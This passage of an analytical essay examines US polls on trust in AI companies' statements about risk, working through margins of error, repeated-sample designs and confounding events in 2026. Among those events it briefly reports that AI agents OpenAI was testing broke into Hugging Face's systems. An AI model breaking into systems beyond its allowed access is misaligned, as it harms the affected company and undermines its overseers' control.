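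Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Trust also fell among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, although Rutgers found that their confidence in AI itself had risen since late 2024. Republicans may be gaining confidence in the technology while losing trust in the businesses that use it, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

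### Whether a change exceeds chance

Two polls can differ by chance, just as two parties in one poll can. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people and a design effect *D*, the margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(D × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]).

For two polls of 1,200 people with a design effect of 1.5 and shares near half, that gives

1.96 × √(1.5 × [0.25/1200 + 0.25/1200]) = 0.049, or about 5 points.

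A smaller difference doesn't prove that trust stayed the same. If trust really fell by 5 points, two polls of this size would miss the fall about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,350 people in each poll.

With the same design effect, Gallup's 4-point dip would exceed chance if each year's survey had at least 1,500 respondents. The 10-point fall among young adults would exceed chance with only about 215 young adults surveyed each year, so it is more likely to be real. But it probably overstates the true change, because Gallup singled out young adults for having the steepest decline.

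Quinnipiac's surveys allow a fuller test. The Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,562 adults from 3 to 7 April 2025 and another 1,397 from 19 to 23 March 2026, using the same method. The published margins of error are 2.5 and 3.3 points, but only the second includes the design effect, which works out at about 1.58. The last column of the table applies that design effect to both surveys. The percentages come from the trend tables of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

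| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses are not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 73% | 76% | +3 | 4.0 |
| Those leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% | +10 | 4.5 |
| They do represent my interests | 5% | 5% | 0 | 2.0 |
| Don't know enough to say whether they do | 54% | 46% | −8 | 4.5 |
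| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | +11 | 4.5 |
| Can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% | −1 | 3.7 |

A claim that Americans had grown more dissatisfied with businesses' openness about AI would fail the test, because chance alone could produce a 3-point rise. Unfortunately, openness is the item in the table closest to statements about risk.

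The share of people who feel unrepresented did rise by 10 points, but only 5% felt represented in each year, so the rise doesn't mean that the industry lost supporters. Most of the increase matches the fall in people who said they didn't know enough. The most likely explanation is that people without an opinion formed a negative one. They could have formed it for many reasons over the eleven months, including rising electricity bills, lost jobs and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early March.

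### Interviewing the same people twice

A pollster can reduce the effect of chance by asking the same people again. If nobody's answers change, the result won't either, whereas a new sample would differ slightly by chance. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is *r*, the margin of error for the change is √(1 − r) times what it would be with two separate samples. With *r* at 0.5, a margin of 5 points falls to 3.5.

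The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Opposition to building data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points between the full samples, give or take 4.9. Among the people who answered twice, it rose by 12.5 points, give or take 3.6, which is a similar but more precise estimate.

None of the centre's AI questions was about companies. The centre interviewed half its summer sample in late June and the other half between 7 and 19 July, so a question about companies could have helped show whether trust changed between the two periods. But with about 660 people in each half, the results would have had to differ by about 7 points to rule out chance.

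Repeated interviews have drawbacks too. Some people drop out, and those who stay may start following AI news because interviewers keep asking them about it.

### The events of 2026 and the autumn polls

Three events in the second half of 2026 may well have changed trust in what AI companies say about risk. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

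An event can change opinion only once people hear about it. Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that neither OpenAI nor the company its agents hacked knew about the breach at first. A before-and-after comparison should therefore divide at the day OpenAI disclosed the breach rather than the day it happened.

Lange was reporting on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In May, CBS News (2026) had asked about the companies' motives. The table lists the questions about companies alongside the three events.

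| Date in 2026 | Event | Poll result about companies |
|---|---|---|
| 19–23 March | | Quinnipiac: 76% say businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI |
| 13–15 May | | CBS News: 78% say AI companies and developers encourage AI's use to give themselves more power |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| Shortly before 13 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
| 17–20 September | | Reuters/Ipsos: 73% worry that AI companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society |
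| 24–27 September | | Quinnipiac: 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
| 9 October | OpenAI announces the dismissals | |

The four percentages are close together, but each comes from a different question, so they don't show that suspicion fell 5 points between May and September, or that it held steady. The May question also let people attribute several motives to the companies. In that poll, 78% thought the companies wanted more power and 71% thought they wanted scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both.

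The table omits two other September polls because their reported findings were about AI or the government. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarised an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it.

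Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a science teacher in Utah who complained that the government would let AI companies "do whatever they want". Her complaint was about Trump, though she may well distrust the companies too. The 67% who disapproved of Trump's record on AI could have had him or the companies in mind.

### False signs of a change

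Differences in wording between surveys can look like a change in trust. In late September, 23% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI than the Republicans. Navigator's survey began three days after AP-NORC's ended, and 32% of its respondents trusted Democrats more. But Navigator set the Democrats against "Trump and the Republicans", while AP-NORC named only the two parties. AP-NORC also let people say that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, which 39% chose. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary safety accord between the two surveys, so a reporter could have mistaken the difference in results for a shift toward the Democrats caused by the accord.

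A new panel can have the same effect, and may explain the 15-point jump between Edelman's two 2025 results for China. A pollster who has to switch panels can ask both the same question at the same time. If the new panel is 4 points more trusting, the pollster can subtract 4 points from its later results to compare them with the old panel's.

The effects of events that happen close together are also hard to separate. Amodei's call came in the same month as an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and Trump's summit with technology executives. METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October, the same month as OpenAI's dismissals. Trust may also have been falling anyway, since trust in technology companies dropped worldwide in Edelman's 2026 survey.

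Some of these events could have raised trust among some people and lowered it among others, leaving the average unchanged. People who admired Amodei for speaking up might have trusted Anthropic more, while those who suspected a sales pitch might have trusted it less. In Rutgers's surveys, average confidence in AI stayed flat even though the party with more confidence became the one with less.

Fear of AI can rise without trust falling, and confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make. Between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, while dissatisfaction with businesses' transparency barely changed. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, while overall confidence in AI stayed at 46%. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought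 AI did more harm than good was almost the same in 2023 (40%) and 2026 (39%), but trust in businesses was 6 points higher in 2026.

More fear after a company issues a warning may be a sign of trust. Someone who started worrying about AI because Amodei said it was dangerous has believed an AI company about risk. The 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly agreed with him on that point, whether or not he had persuaded them. A poll that measured only fear would not show whether people believed his warning or had become more afraid of companies like his.

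### What the polls show about each event

Of these questions, only the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about harm in daily life was asked both before and after the Hugging Face breach with the same wording and method. In March, 55% expected more harm than good, and in late September 53% did. The margin for that change is 4.8 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. The breach and Amodei's call therefore probably didn't cause a large, lasting rise in the share of people who expect more harm than good. The question didn't measure trust in OpenAI.

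Too few people may also have heard about the breach for it to affect a national poll. Most participants in Engagious' sessions in July and August had not heard of it. If 30% of adults knew about an event and nobody else changed their mind, trust would have to fall by about 17 points among those who knew for the national figure to fall by 5 points.

Amodei's call reached more people. Lange reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. A change of just over 7 points among them would move the national figure by 5 points. The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, but without an earlier reading it can't show whether the companies changed anyone's mind.

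The poll did have an earlier reading on another question, whether AI was having a negative impact on society. The share who thought so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was the same size, chance could explain a change of nearly 4 points even without a design effect. The record high is also weak evidence of a change, because if Reuters/Ipsos asked every month and opinion never changed, the seventh reading would still be the highest about one time in seven. And because the question is about AI's effects, even a clear rise would not show that people had lost trust in the companies.

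The September polls came before the October dismissals. YouGov asked Americans on 13 November how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies were, but the answers could show an effect only if compared with answers to the same question from before the dismissals. Quinnipiac could provide such a comparison by repeating its September question on AI company leaders. With a sample of the same size, the share who trust them would have to fall from 24% to below 20%, or rise above 28%, for the change to exceed chance. Other events will have happened by then, and they could also have affected trust.

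Morning Consult is better placed to test the effect of the dismissals. Laughlin explains that it tracks dozens of AI brands every day in more than 40 countries. An analyst could compare trust in OpenAI in the weeks before and after 9 October, and check that it wasn't already falling. The analyst could then subtract the change for other AI brands, to remove whatever affected the whole industry. Suppose trust in OpenAI fell from 32% to 26% while average trust in the other brands fell from 25% to 23%. The dismissals would then account for

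(26 − 32) − (23 − 25) = −4 points.

This comparison needs many answers because it combines four readings. With 1,200 answers for each reading, a design effect of 1.5 and different people rating OpenAI and the other brands, the margin of error would be about 6 points. With 5,000 for each, it would be about 3, small enough to detect a 4-point effect. The subtraction would understate the damage if the dismissals also hurt trust in OpenAI's rivals, and overstate it if the rivals gained from them. Because Morning Consult's question is about doing the right thing, even a clear fall wouldn't show that fewer people believed what OpenAI says about risk.
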